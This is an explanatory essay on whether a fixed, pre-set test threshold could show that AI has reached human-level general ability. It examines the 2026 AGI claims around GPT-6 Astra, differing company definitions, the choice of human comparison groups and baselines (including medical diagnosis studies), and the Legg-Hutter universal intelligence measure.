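# Can a fixed capability bar show when AI has matched human general ability?

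## What is a fixed capability bar, and who relies on one?

AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Definitions differ on which people, which tasks and how well the AI must perform, and researchers have no agreed test. One proposed solution is a fixed capability bar, which is a test result chosen in advance that would qualify any system reaching it as having human-level general ability. In September 2026 two prominent industry figures announced that AGI had arrived, but neither used such a bar.

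On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to an account of the briefing quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived." The same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, according to *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (The Next Web, 2026).

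In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the AGI Society, a research association, found no definition, test or evidentiary threshold in either claim. Brockman did boast on launch day about one result on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the games, wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI."

Huang had already declared AGI once that year. He cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw the first time and the launch of Astra the second (TechSpot, 2026). OpenAI's leaders also gave varying answers. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) lists three within ten days. Chief executive Sam Altman said OpenAI was not quite there but would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. Chief research officer Mark Chen said it had come 80% of the way, though it is hard to know what that figure measures. Then Brockman gave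 his welcome.

The term "Artificial General Intelligence" has been loose from the start. Its earliest known use is by Gubrud (1997), in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper on future weapons. Gubrud meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and could be used in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. Few people noticed the term. Around 2002, the researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were looking for a book title less provocative than "Real AI", and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel recounts this in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* and admits that "general" is a problematic word, since no real intelligence is totally general.

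The people who spread the term AGI wanted a name for broad, ambitious research at a time when most of the field worked on single tasks such as chess, and they had little need to define when the goal would be reached. Goertzel still calls the human level "an arbitrary point" in an interview with Musser for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. In the same article, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google separates generality from level of skill. He considers a pocket calculator superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models general though barely articulate. On that view, AGI arrived several years ago. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, says today's systems do not yet qualify, because a truly intelligent one would not need to read the entire internet first.

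### Most, all, match, outperform

The companies now building these systems have put their own working definitions into print. OpenAI's Charter, which dates from 2018, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." At Google DeepMind, Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, write of AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks." Microsoft's version comes from its AI chief, Suleyman (2025), in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, who says that AGI is often seen as the point at which AI can "match human performance at all tasks." (Suleyman is reporting common usage there, so this is looser than a company definition.)

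A system can meet one of these three definitions and fail another, even though they sound like the same idea. Suppose all three referred to the same ten tasks and the same people. System A does better than people on four tasks, equally well on four and worse on two. System B does exactly as well as people on all ten. System C does better on nine and worse on one.

| Wording | System A | System B | System C |
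|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: outperform at most | No (4 of 10) | No (0 of 10) | Yes (9 of 10) |
| Dragan and colleagues: at least as capable at most | Yes (8 of 10) | Yes (10 of 10) | Yes (9 of 10) |
| Suleyman: match at all | No (8 of 10) | Yes (10 of 10) | No (9 of 10) |

Google DeepMind's wording is the easiest to satisfy, since any system that meets OpenAI's or Microsoft's also meets it. Those two cannot be ranked by difficulty, because B meets only one of them and C meets only the other.

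Even this ordering is unreliable, because the task lists differ. Economically valuable work includes plumbing and nursing, while a list of cognitive tasks leaves out most manual skills and includes many tasks that nobody is paid to do. A definition that says "most" must also specify whether it counts tasks, hours or wages. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, uses wages. He prefers the term "transformative AI", and according to *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026), he sets the threshold at the point where AI agents could get themselves hired, without revealing that they are AI, for 50% of "money-weighted" jobs.

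Some of the argument over Astra depends on whether a definition says "all" or "most". Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age, in *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. If he is right, Astra fails a definition that says "all", but it could still meet one that says "most" despite many such failures.

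### The five parts of a bar

Turning a definition into a bar takes several further decisions, as an invented example shows. Suppose an accountancy body collects 50 broken spreadsheets, ten for each of five kinds of fault, and marks every repair right or wrong. It now has a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. The body gives the spreadsheets to 40 practising accountants, who work alone, without the internet, for ten minutes on each. On average they repair 37 of the 50, or 74%. That figure is a human baseline, the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. The body then announces that the first AI system to reach 74% under the same conditions, with one attempt per spreadsheet, will count as matching the accountants at this work.

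In general form a bar is a statement that the score of system S on tasks T under conditions C is at least θ:

score(S, T, C) ≥ θ

Here T is the 50 spreadsheets, C covers the ten minutes, the single attempt and the missing internet, and θ is 74%. Two more choices sit inside the formula without a letter of their own. The word "score" conceals a rule for combining 50 separate results into one number, and θ comes from a particular group of people. So whoever sets a bar makes five choices:

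- the comparison group (practising accountants, and not students or the best accountant in the country)
- the task set
- the test conditions, including time, tools and number of attempts
- the rule for combining scores
- the threshold, which might be the group's average, its top tenth or some round number.

Any one of these choices can reverse the result. Imagine a system that repairs nine out of ten spreadsheets for each of four kinds of fault, but only two out of ten for a fifth. It passes with 38 of 50, or 76%. If the body had required 74% on each kind of fault separately, the system would have failed with the same answers. If the body had instead set the bar at the average score of students, which might be 50%, a much weaker system would have passed months earlier.

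OpenAI has also used a looser definition of AGI, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", in *Our vision for the future of AGI*. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, responded in Information Age with a series of questions: "Which humans? Smarter at what? Across which environments? Under what conditions?" She also asked about tools and memory. The answers would supply most of a fixed capability bar, but it would still need a rule for combining scores and a threshold.

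"Fixed" means that none of the five changes after the announcement. Only S may vary, as new systems come out and take the test. This matters because there are now many benchmarks with widely varying results, and someone who picks the test after seeing the scores can usually get the verdict they want. Astra's scores alone could support either verdict. It scored 97.6% on a set of very hard mathematics problems and 41.4% on a test of office automation, according to OpenAI figures cited by the AGI Society. People have moved the line in both directions. For decades, according to Musser, the field responded to each advance, in chess, Go or conversation, by redrawing the boundary so that machines still fell short, and the leading laboratories have lately been trying to erase the distinction.

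A fixed bar keeps any mistakes it contains. If the accountancy body finds that six of its answer keys are wrong, it can correct them, but the corrected version is a new bar with a new date, and earlier results do not automatically carry over to it.

Some years later, the three best systems might score 49, 49 and 50 out of 50. The benchmark is then saturated, meaning that the best systems score too close to the maximum for it to tell them apart. Saturation is different from passing the bar, though the two are easy to confuse. In this example a system passes at 37, and the test can still distinguish between systems for some time afterwards. Passing and saturation happen at nearly the same time only when people also score close to the maximum. Neither proves general ability, and the AGI Society notes that ARC Prize warns against treating saturation of its own games as proof of AGI.

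### Passing, ability and employment

When a system clears a bar, people tend to make three different claims in quick succession. The first is that it passed the test, in this case by repairing 38 of these 50 spreadsheets. The second is that it has the ability the test is meant to measure, which is skill with spreadsheets here and general intelligence for a more ambitious bar. The third is that it can do a worker's job.

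The first claim is a matter of record, but inferring the ability from it depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Examiners routinely make this inference about people, and it is mostly sound because people who do well on one set of mental tasks tend to do well on others. A machine may have reached the same score in a different way. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argues in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that exams written for people, such as the bar exam, cannot distinguish a system that repeats its training data from one that learns flexibly, so a machine's score does not imply that it can do what a person with that score could. Fletcher and Khan add that benchmarks mostly pose well-specified problems, whereas human intelligence shows most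 clearly when goals conflict and much of the information is missing. They treat benchmark results as insufficient evidence for AGI, though probably necessary.

Whether an AI has general ability is also a separate question from whether it can do a job. An accountant has to find out which spreadsheet matters, chase a colleague for the missing figures and answer for the result. A narrow program can also take over a job without having general ability, if the job consists of one repeated calculation. Spreadsheet software already outdoes any person at complex financial sums, as Fletcher and Khan observe, and nobody calls it AGI.

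The company definitions concern different claims. OpenAI's Charter is about work, so it belongs with the last of the three, while Google DeepMind's wording is about ability. Neither definition mentions a test result, so neither is a bar until somebody makes the five choices.

### Who needs a bar

A vague definition of AGI does little harm to a marketing department. Some critics quoted by Fortune (2026) think that technology companies like the term precisely because it is ill-defined, which makes it easy to claim big strides. Altman has called it an "irrelevant marketing term". The vagueness is a problem for people who must act, or have promised to act, when AGI is reached.

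Contracts are the clearest example. For years, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft made some of Microsoft's rights depend on whether OpenAI had reached AGI, until the two companies substituted calendar dates in April 2026. Fletcher and Khan argue that such a clause changes incentives even when the technology doesn't change, because it can reward delay and a shifting definition. The question of what counts as AGI has also reached the courts, where Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI included the claim that GPT-4 and two of its successors were already a form of AGI. OpenAI's Charter also relies on the term. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. The Charter says a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", but what counts as success depends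 on the definition of AGI, which remains unsettled.

Forecasters need a bar to check whether they were right. Altman and Masayoshi Son of SoftBank both predicted AGI by 2030, but no one can judge either prediction without agreeing on what result would count as AGI. The psychologist Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage instead listed ten tasks in advance, with success on eight as strong evidence of generality.

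Lawmakers face a similar problem when they write rules that carry penalties. Some government strategies and policies already refer to AGI, and Mitchell points out in Scientific American that the choice of definition could change how they apply. Pei Wang of Temple University thinks it is "simply impossible" to write one regulation that fits all the definitions in use. A developer could not tell whether such a rule covered its system, and a regulator would have trouble proving that it did.

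The laboratories already use thresholds for narrower abilities. OpenAI's safety rules include a "critical" level for cybersecurity, which a model reaches if it can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at that level. Fried reports that the company had slowed the release to add safety testing once it judged that the model might reach it, and then limited the strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers.

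## Which people set the human level?

AI companies define AGI by comparing it with "humans" without saying which humans they mean. Fletcher and Khan list several readings: the best person at each task, a person picked at random, the average across everyone, or many people working together. These can give very different human levels, because people differ widely on almost any test.

Suppose adults' scores on an invented 100-point test follow a bell curve with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 15, so that about two thirds of people score between 45 and 75. Any point on the curve is then

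score = 60 + 15z

where z counts standard deviations above the mean. The median adult, with half of all people above and half below, has z = 0 and scores 60. If someone gathers ten random adults and keeps only the best score, z averages about 1.54, which gives 83. The 99th percentile, which only one adult in a hundred beats, has z = 2.33 and comes to about 95.

An AI system that scores 80 on the test does better than 91% of adults. But it would lose to the best of ten random adults about six times in ten, and its score is 15 points below the 99th percentile. A newspaper could therefore correctly report either that AI has passed the human level or that it is still below it.

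### From the median adult to the team

Two Google DeepMind papers choose different groups, although Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI, co-wrote both. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which discusses what might follow AGI, places AGI at roughly the median performance of today's humans on most cognitive tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school.

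Burnell and colleagues justify the schooling requirement on the grounds that real-world situations call for knowledge that people usually acquire by adulthood and sharpen through formal education. Other researchers go a little further and speak of a "well-educated adult". The requirement raises the bar by different amounts on different tests. If people who finished secondary school average 65 on the invented test, a system that scores 62 matches adults in general but falls short of that group.

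The median adult is also a composite that few real people match. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, attention and reasoning, and one milestone they describe is a system that scores above the human median on all ten. At most half of the people in the sample can do that, and in practice far fewer will, since most people are weak in at least one faculty. A system that matches the median on every faculty therefore has more even abilities than most people.

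The median adult is a nearly useless standard for specialised work. Most people asked to diagnose a rare infection would be guessing, so matching them would show very little. Testers therefore turn to working specialists, as the accountancy body did with its spreadsheets, and as the research group METR does when it times human experts on software tasks. But a specialist sets the level in only one field. A bar for general ability needs a lawyer for the legal questions, a nurse for the nursing questions, and so on, and the resulting "human" is a composite with more expertise than any one person has. Genewein and colleagues think a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks would arguably already be a form of superintelligence. A "human level" set by specialists is therefore higher than what their paper calls AGI.

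The best specialist in each field is an even harder standard to meet, and it is harder to measure reliably. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, made this kind of comparison when she described the coding ability of Claude, the company's model, as comparable to that of the company's top engineers, according to Fletcher and Khan. The best score depends on how many people the tester sampled. On the invented test, the best of ten adults averages 83 and the best of a hundred from the same population averages about 98. The best score in a group of ten also typically lands about nine points above or below its average, while the group's mean typically lands within about five points of 60. Burnell and colleagues consider requiring a system to reach the sample maximum on every faculty, and they observe that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify. A percentile is safer, although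 they add that no practical sample is likely to include the full range of human ability.

The remaining option is a team, which sets a definite level only if we also specify how its members combine their answers. If three people each have a 60% chance of answering any given question correctly, a majority vote would be right about 65% of the time. If they could instead recognise the right answer whenever any of them found it, they would reach about 94%. Both figures assume that the three make their mistakes independently, but real colleagues tend to get the same hard questions wrong. Genewein and colleagues use a team as the bar only for superintelligence, which they define as outperforming large collectives of experts on virtually all tasks. They count a collective's score as the best that a well-coordinated group could achieve, whether through its strongest member or by working together.

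### Collecting a human score

Burnell and colleagues recommend giving a large sample of people the same tasks as the AI, with the same instructions, answer format and access to tools, and then reporting what percentage of them the system outperforms. Published baselines are often much less thorough.

The best recent evidence comes from tests of vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 101 papers that introduced such benchmarks. Of these, 52 reported no human baseline, and about 28 more gave a human score without saying how many people were tested. One paper stated a time limit for its participants, and one gave the screen resolution. *HumanVQA* calls this a gap in documentation because the original studies may have been well run, but readers cannot tell which ones were.

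The measured human level is less reliable when fewer people are tested. If a tester draws ten adults at random from the invented population, their average will usually fall between 51 and 69, so a system that scores 65 could be well above the measured human level or slightly below it, depending on which adults were drawn. With a hundred adults, the average will usually fall between 57 and 63.

A larger human sample would not help if it were drawn from the wrong people. In *Performance of Claude 3.5 Sonnet Compared to Human Readers*, Litwin and Parente (2026) gave an AI model 20 diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and compared it with the people who had answered the same multiple-choice questions on the journal's website. Human accuracy ranged from 9% on the hardest case to 63% on the easiest. The model, already old when the paper came out, was right about half the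 time and did significantly better than the readers. But a website poll collects answers from whoever chooses to respond, and people who respond out of curiosity have no particular reason to spend half an hour on the case first. Litwin and Parente call for further research that uses licensed physicians as the comparison.

Kang and colleagues also measured how much the same people's scores change under different test conditions. They took 960 picture questions from ten benchmarks, reduced each to two answer choices, and gave them to 100 people online and 20 in a laboratory. Participants saw some pictures for 80 milliseconds and others for as long as they liked. Eighty milliseconds is long enough to catch the gist of a scene but generally too short to move the eyes. The question came either before or after the picture, and each participant worked under all four combinations of viewing time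 and question order.

Online participants got 67% right when they glimpsed the picture before learning the question, and 81% when they knew the question and could take their time. On one of the ten benchmarks, the gap was 24 points. Of 20 AI models tested on the same questions, 13 outscored people in the first condition and six outscored people in the second. Whether the other seven beat humans therefore depended on the conditions under which people were tested, which almost none of the 101 papers had reported.

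The format of the answers matters about as much. On a smaller set of questions, human accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points when people chose among the original options (up to five) instead of two. The models' accuracy fell by 18 to 26 points. A tester who borrows a human score from an older paper can easily make an unequal comparison by accident, for example between people who had two options and an AI that had five.

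A human score can partly reflect the equipment participants used. One of the ten benchmarks, V*, asks about small details in large photographs, and its published human accuracy is 98.95%. Kang and colleagues' participants scored 61% at best, where random guessing would score 50%. They could not zoom in, and many of the details may have been too small to see on the screen. The scores are only roughly comparable because the new study used a sample of the questions in a simpler format. Still, a model that scores 80% on V* would be far below the published human baseline but far above the new one. On another benchmark, Winoground, the published and new scores were within two points of each other, so careful baselines can agree.

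Much of this would be easy to report. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI's chemical and biological abilities, lists what a developer should state about a human baseline: how many people took part, their qualifications, how the tester recruited them, what resources they had, and any differences between their test and the AI's. A developer with no human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three AI developers' reports from spring 2025 with that standard and finds that they gave many of the recommended details inconsistently. A few of the details appear in none of the three reports.

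### Twenty-one doctors and a simulated panel

Medicine has produced some of the most quoted claims that AI outperforms people, and one of them shows how much the comparison depends on which doctors are chosen. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a step-by-step exercise. The doctor or AI starts with a few sentences about the patient, then asks questions, orders tests and finally gives a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file reveals only the information requested. A second model grades the diagnosis, counting it as correct if it would lead to largely the same treatment as the correct diagnosis.

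The researchers, who work at Microsoft, also built a system called MAI-DxO for the exercise. In it, one language model plays five doctors who debate each case. One doctor keeps a ranked list of possible diseases, for instance, and another looks for evidence against the leading candidate. Using OpenAI's o3 model, MAI-DxO diagnosed 80% of cases correctly, or 85.5% when the researchers configured it for higher accuracy at greater expense. A group of American and British physicians with a median of 12 years' experience averaged 20%.

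According to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, those physicians were 21 generalists who could not use search engines, textbooks or AI, or consult colleagues or specialists. A ban on looking things up handicaps a doctor more than a language model. Genewein and colleagues list the capacity to memorise large parts of the internet among the advantages that today's AI systems already have, so a model can recall much of what a doctor would need to look up.

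A later version of the study relaxed this rule. In October 2026, the journal *Science* published a comparison in which the general physicians could use textbooks and the internet. MAI-DxO was still more than twice as accurate on over 300 very unusual cases, down from four times as accurate in 2025, according to Lapid's (2026) Reuters report, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*. The later study shows that the AI keeps its lead over generalists when they can look things up. Access to these resources may not explain the whole difference between the two results, because this wasn't a controlled experiment on that question and other things may have changed between versions.

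A generalist facing a rare blood disorder is working outside their usual range. A haematologist would presumably do better on that case but worse on one about the heart. Since MAI-DxO imitates five doctors in discussion, the fairest comparison might be with five actual doctors from different specialties who discuss each case together. MAI-DxO could well beat them too, but its lead over individual generalists doesn't show that it would, and the gap would probably be smaller.

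At the far end of the scale is the medical profession as a whole. Every one of the 304 cases has a published diagnosis, which the researchers used as the answer key. Somebody in medicine must have worked it out, with more time and more colleagues than the 21 doctors had. Measured against the profession, the human score is 100% by construction and no AI system could exceed it. (An answer key that comes from human experts always has this property, which is one reason why tests of this sort can't show that a system is better than the best people.)

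AI's lead over physicians may also be smaller on more ordinary cases. Lapid reports that MAI-DxO also outperformed physicians on scenarios from a database of emergency-room admissions. In a separate study of emergency-room diagnosis, an OpenAI model was correct or nearly correct in 67% of cases and physicians in 55%, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). That is a lead of 12 percentage points, compared with 60 in the first MAI-DxO study. The two leads aren't directly comparable because the systems and scoring differ, but a smaller lead is what we would expect if the journal's puzzle cases put doctors at an unusual disadvantage.

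For a patient, the relevant comparison depends on which doctors are otherwise available. Someone who would otherwise see one hurried generalist could learn a good deal from the Microsoft result, but a patient in a teaching hospital, where generalists can easily consult specialists, would learn less.

### Does "human level" refer to anything?

Some critics go further and say that no choice of people could make "human level" precise. In *The Relativity of AGI*, a mathematical paper on whether AGI has a coherent definition, Majumdar (2026) argues that performance "at the level of a human" has no well-defined reference point. People differ in their education, culture, upbringing and access to tools, and there is no standard list of tasks on which to compare them, no agreed way to add up their abilities and no fixed budget of time or other resources. Majumdar adds that even a fixed representative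 human would not be general in any formal sense, because human skills are adapted to a narrow range of circumstances and people routinely fail at tasks that are trivial for machines, such as large-scale arithmetic. He concludes that "human-level intelligence" is only "a sociological comparison".

Variation among people does not by itself rule out a fixed bar. Adults differ in height, but an architect can still say that a doorway is taller than 99% of them because everybody agrees on how to measure height. There is no such agreement for general ability, so the part of Majumdar's first argument about tasks, aggregation and resources is a stronger objection than the part about variation among people.

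Genewein and colleagues point out that humans become more capable as they gain better technology, education and textbooks, which makes the human threshold "a moving target". On the invented test, suppose that new software raises the average adult's score from 60 to 75. An AI system that scored 70 was above the human average before the software came out and is below it afterwards, though the system has not changed. The doctors in the Microsoft studies are a small real example of the same problem, because a physician with a search engine is in some respects a different comparison group from the same physician without one.

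Letting the human level shift with new technology becomes odd when that technology is AI itself. If people may use any tool, they can use the system under test, and anyone who passes on its answers will always match it. Genewein and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which humans could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and giving it the work. They also consider a definition under which a system counts as superintelligent when adding a large group of people to it makes virtually no difference to the result. They set it aside because it puts the bar higher than their own definition, perhaps much higher, and because it could mislead readers into thinking that people had become obsolete, when people would still have to direct the system towards results they find worthwhile.

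### Naming the group and the date

The obvious reply is to stop saying "human" and describe the group: for example, adults with at least a secondary education, tested in 2026, without AI. In the notation of the previous section, the threshold becomes

θ = median score on tasks T of group G, tested in year Y under conditions C

Once a tester has filled in the letters and run the test, θ is a number that later inventions can't change. Genewein and colleagues use a version of this reply for superintelligence. Their standard is a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology available in 2010. They specify the date so that the experts can't build a superintelligence to solve the problem for them.

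The reply answers much of Majumdar's first argument, and his own framework supports it. He treats AGI as a claim about a system relative to a stated family of tasks, a distribution over those tasks, a performance measure and a resource budget. He calls strong claims that omit these "not false but undefined", so someone who states them has met his objection.

His second reason still holds, but it is weaker than it looks. If "general" means equally good at everything, a bar set by people can't show that AI is general, since people aren't. But most people who ask whether AI has reached the human level want to know whether it can do the range of things that people do, so the gaps in human ability are part of the standard they have in mind.

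In practice the reply has other weak points. The conditions need as much detail as the group does: Kang and colleagues' participants took all their tests in one study, and their score still moved by 14 points with the way they saw the pictures. A dated group can also be impossible to test. Nobody can assemble tens of thousands of experts and confine them to the technology of 2010 for a decade, so Genewein and colleagues' yardstick helps a reader to picture superintelligence without giving anybody a threshold to measure. (They offer it as an informal illustration.)

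Even a group that was easy to test in 2026 may not stay available. Benchmark questions leak onto the internet, where AI developers may train on them, and the tester then needs new questions and a new human score. By 2036 it may be hard to find adults whose schooling and working habits have not been influenced by AI. A tester could prepare by having the original group answer many more questions than the benchmark needs and keeping the rest secret, but this adds to the cost of an already expensive exercise, and the secret questions will eventually run out.

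Finally, a reference group from a particular date may no longer be the relevant one. Two companies that have tied a contract to AGI benefit from a fixed threshold, because neither can later argue that humans have improved. But an employer deciding in 2036 whether to hire a person or buy a system needs to compare the system with applicants from 2036, rather than with the median adult of 2026. Those applicants will probably have AI tools of their own.

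## Which tasks must be included, and how are uneven results combined?

A tester who has settled on a comparison group still needs to choose tasks, and that choice can change which system looks more capable. Suppose System D scores 90 on written tasks and 40 on picture tasks, while System E scores 60 and 80. On a test with eight written tasks and two picture tasks, D averages 80 and E averages 64. On a test with five of each, D averages 65 and E averages 70.

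Even with equal weights, the scores depend on how the tester divides up the tasks. If the tester treats photographs, diagrams and video as separate categories and gives each the same weight as writing, D's score falls to 52.5 and E's rises to 75, though neither system has changed. A list also gives no weight to tasks it leaves out, and no list can include everything that people do.

### Every task a computer could pose

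One way to avoid choosing is to leave nothing out. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula takes that range to be every environment a computer program could generate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- Υ (the Greek capital upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.
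- π is the agent, which can be anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses its next action.
- μ is an environment, which answers each action with a new observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all computable environments whose rewards add up to at most 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen "reference machine".

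One very simple environment gives a shrinking reward each time the agent does the opposite of its last action. An agent that always alternates collects all the available reward. The formula multiplies the agent's result in each environment by that environment's weight, then adds the products.

Since there are infinitely many environments, they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter halve the weight for each extra bit of complexity, so an environment of 5 bits counts for 1/32 and one of 10 bits for 1/1,024. They justify this by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests reward the same preference. Someone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 is supposed to answer 10, although a more complicated rule also fits the four numbers and gives 58.

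The formula sensibly gives specialised machines low scores. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a very high reward in one environment, which has a small weight, and very little reward in any other, so its universal intelligence is very low. Legg and Hutter argue that a crude program that records which actions have led to reward would score higher, because almost every environment has some regularity it could exploit.

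Nobody can calculate the score, however. Finding the shortest program that describes an environment would require running all the shorter candidates to see what they produce. Some never stop, and no general method can identify which ones. This is the halting problem, which *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) gives as the reason the measure is incomputable. Legg and Hutter present their formula as a definition of intelligence rather than a practical test. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) calls this its major downside.

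The formula doesn't provide a human threshold either. Legg and Hutter do not know how well a person would score. Much of the brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses, so they suggest that people may not have much more universal intelligence than some machine learning algorithms.

The weights also have little to do with how much people care about each task. The formula gives chess far more weight than a shift on a hospital ward, because a short program can contain the rules of chess, while a description of the shift would be enormously long. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that performance on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determines the score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that.

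Even this formula requires a choice of reference machine, because the length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. Legg and Hutter reply that changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to any description, and that this number is small for reasonable machines. But the formula halves an environment's weight for each extra bit, so ten extra bits divide the weight by 1,024, even when the description is a million bits long.

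Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much the choice of weights can matter. They take the best possible agent under one set of weights and look at its first action. Then they construct an environment that never rewards an agent that starts with that action and gives the maximum reward to any other agent. A suitable reference machine gives this one environment 99.9% of the weight. The originally best agent then scores at most 0.001, while any agent with a different first action scores at least 0.999. A related construction brings an agent that does nothing arbitrarily close to the top score. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

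They consider such machines unnatural, and their contrived examples do not show that two ordinary programming languages would rank real AI systems differently. But there is no agreed definition of a natural machine, so a tester using the formula would still have to choose which machine to use.

A practical test replaces the infinite sum with a short one:

score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here s₁ is the result on the first task, w₁ is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. The tester chooses these weights in place of Legg and Hutter's, even when every task counts equally. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, use the original measure only as informal grounding for their account of AGI and superintelligence. For readers who find "all computable tasks" too broad, they suggest limiting it to tasks of "current and future human interest". That would suit a human-level bar much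 better, but someone would have to decide which tasks interest people and how much each one counts.

### What the choice of tasks can change

Majumdar proves a general version of what happened to Systems D and E. He defines AGI as passing a set of conditions, such as breadth and the ability to adapt, that depend on how often each task comes up (the task distribution). He proves that the same agent can count as AGI under one distribution but not under another, even when the family of tasks, the performance measure and the resource budget stay the same.

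The proof assumes only that the agent does better on some task than on another. It puts all the weight first on the stronger task and then on the weaker one, with pass marks set between the two results, so the agent passes the first test and fails the second. The theorem therefore applies to almost any system, but it relies on extreme distributions that put all the weight on one task, and nobody would test general ability that way. The theorem supports his view that a claim of AGI has to name its tasks and weights, but it doesn't show whether two sensible lists would give different results for a particular system.

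Majumdar also claims that an "arbitrarily small" change in the tasks can overturn a verdict, but the proof supports a narrower claim. It requires a task that the agent fails, and that task must get more weight than the bar allows for failure. If a bar allows a system to fail 5% of tasks and the system fails none, the tester has to move more than 5% of the weight to a task the system can't do. If the system already fails 4%, moving just over 1% is enough. A tester can therefore show how secure a pass is by reporting how far the system cleared the bar.

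### Lists based on human ability

Most attempts to test for AGI start from what people can do. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sets out an influential early scheme from Google DeepMind. The scheme separates performance (how well a system does a task) from generality (how wide a range of tasks it does at that level).

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
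|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| Competent | at least the median skilled adult | Siri | none |
| Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | none |
| Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue | none |
| Superhuman | better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | none |

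"Skilled" here means having the skill in question, so the comparison group for writing in English is people who are literate and fluent in English. A general system earns a level by reaching it on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. Physical tasks are optional. In September 2023 the leading chatbots were Competent at short essays and simple coding, but Morris and colleagues judged them Emerging on most tasks and therefore rated them Emerging overall.

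The separation helps with the dispute between Agüera y Arcas, who thinks AGI arrived several years ago, and people who think it is still to come. Morris and colleagues agree with him that generality is crucial, but add that a system must also be reliably correct. Their table classes his kind of AGI as Emerging, whereas many other definitions correspond to Competent.

The Levels are still not a fixed bar, because Morris and colleagues don't say which tasks belong on the list or what share of them a system must pass. They expect the share to be very high but below 100%, since a person can be generally intelligent without being good at everything. They also want a "living benchmark" that testers keep adding tasks to. This would make it harder for a developer to train a system for the test, but it would also change the bar after it was announced.

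*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is much more specific. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, an account of human intelligence that many psychologists use to design tests. The theory came from factor analysis, in which researchers give many tests to many people, find groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well, and infer a broad ability behind each group.

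The list has ten such abilities, each worth 10% of an overall AGI score. Hendrycks and colleagues used it to score two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

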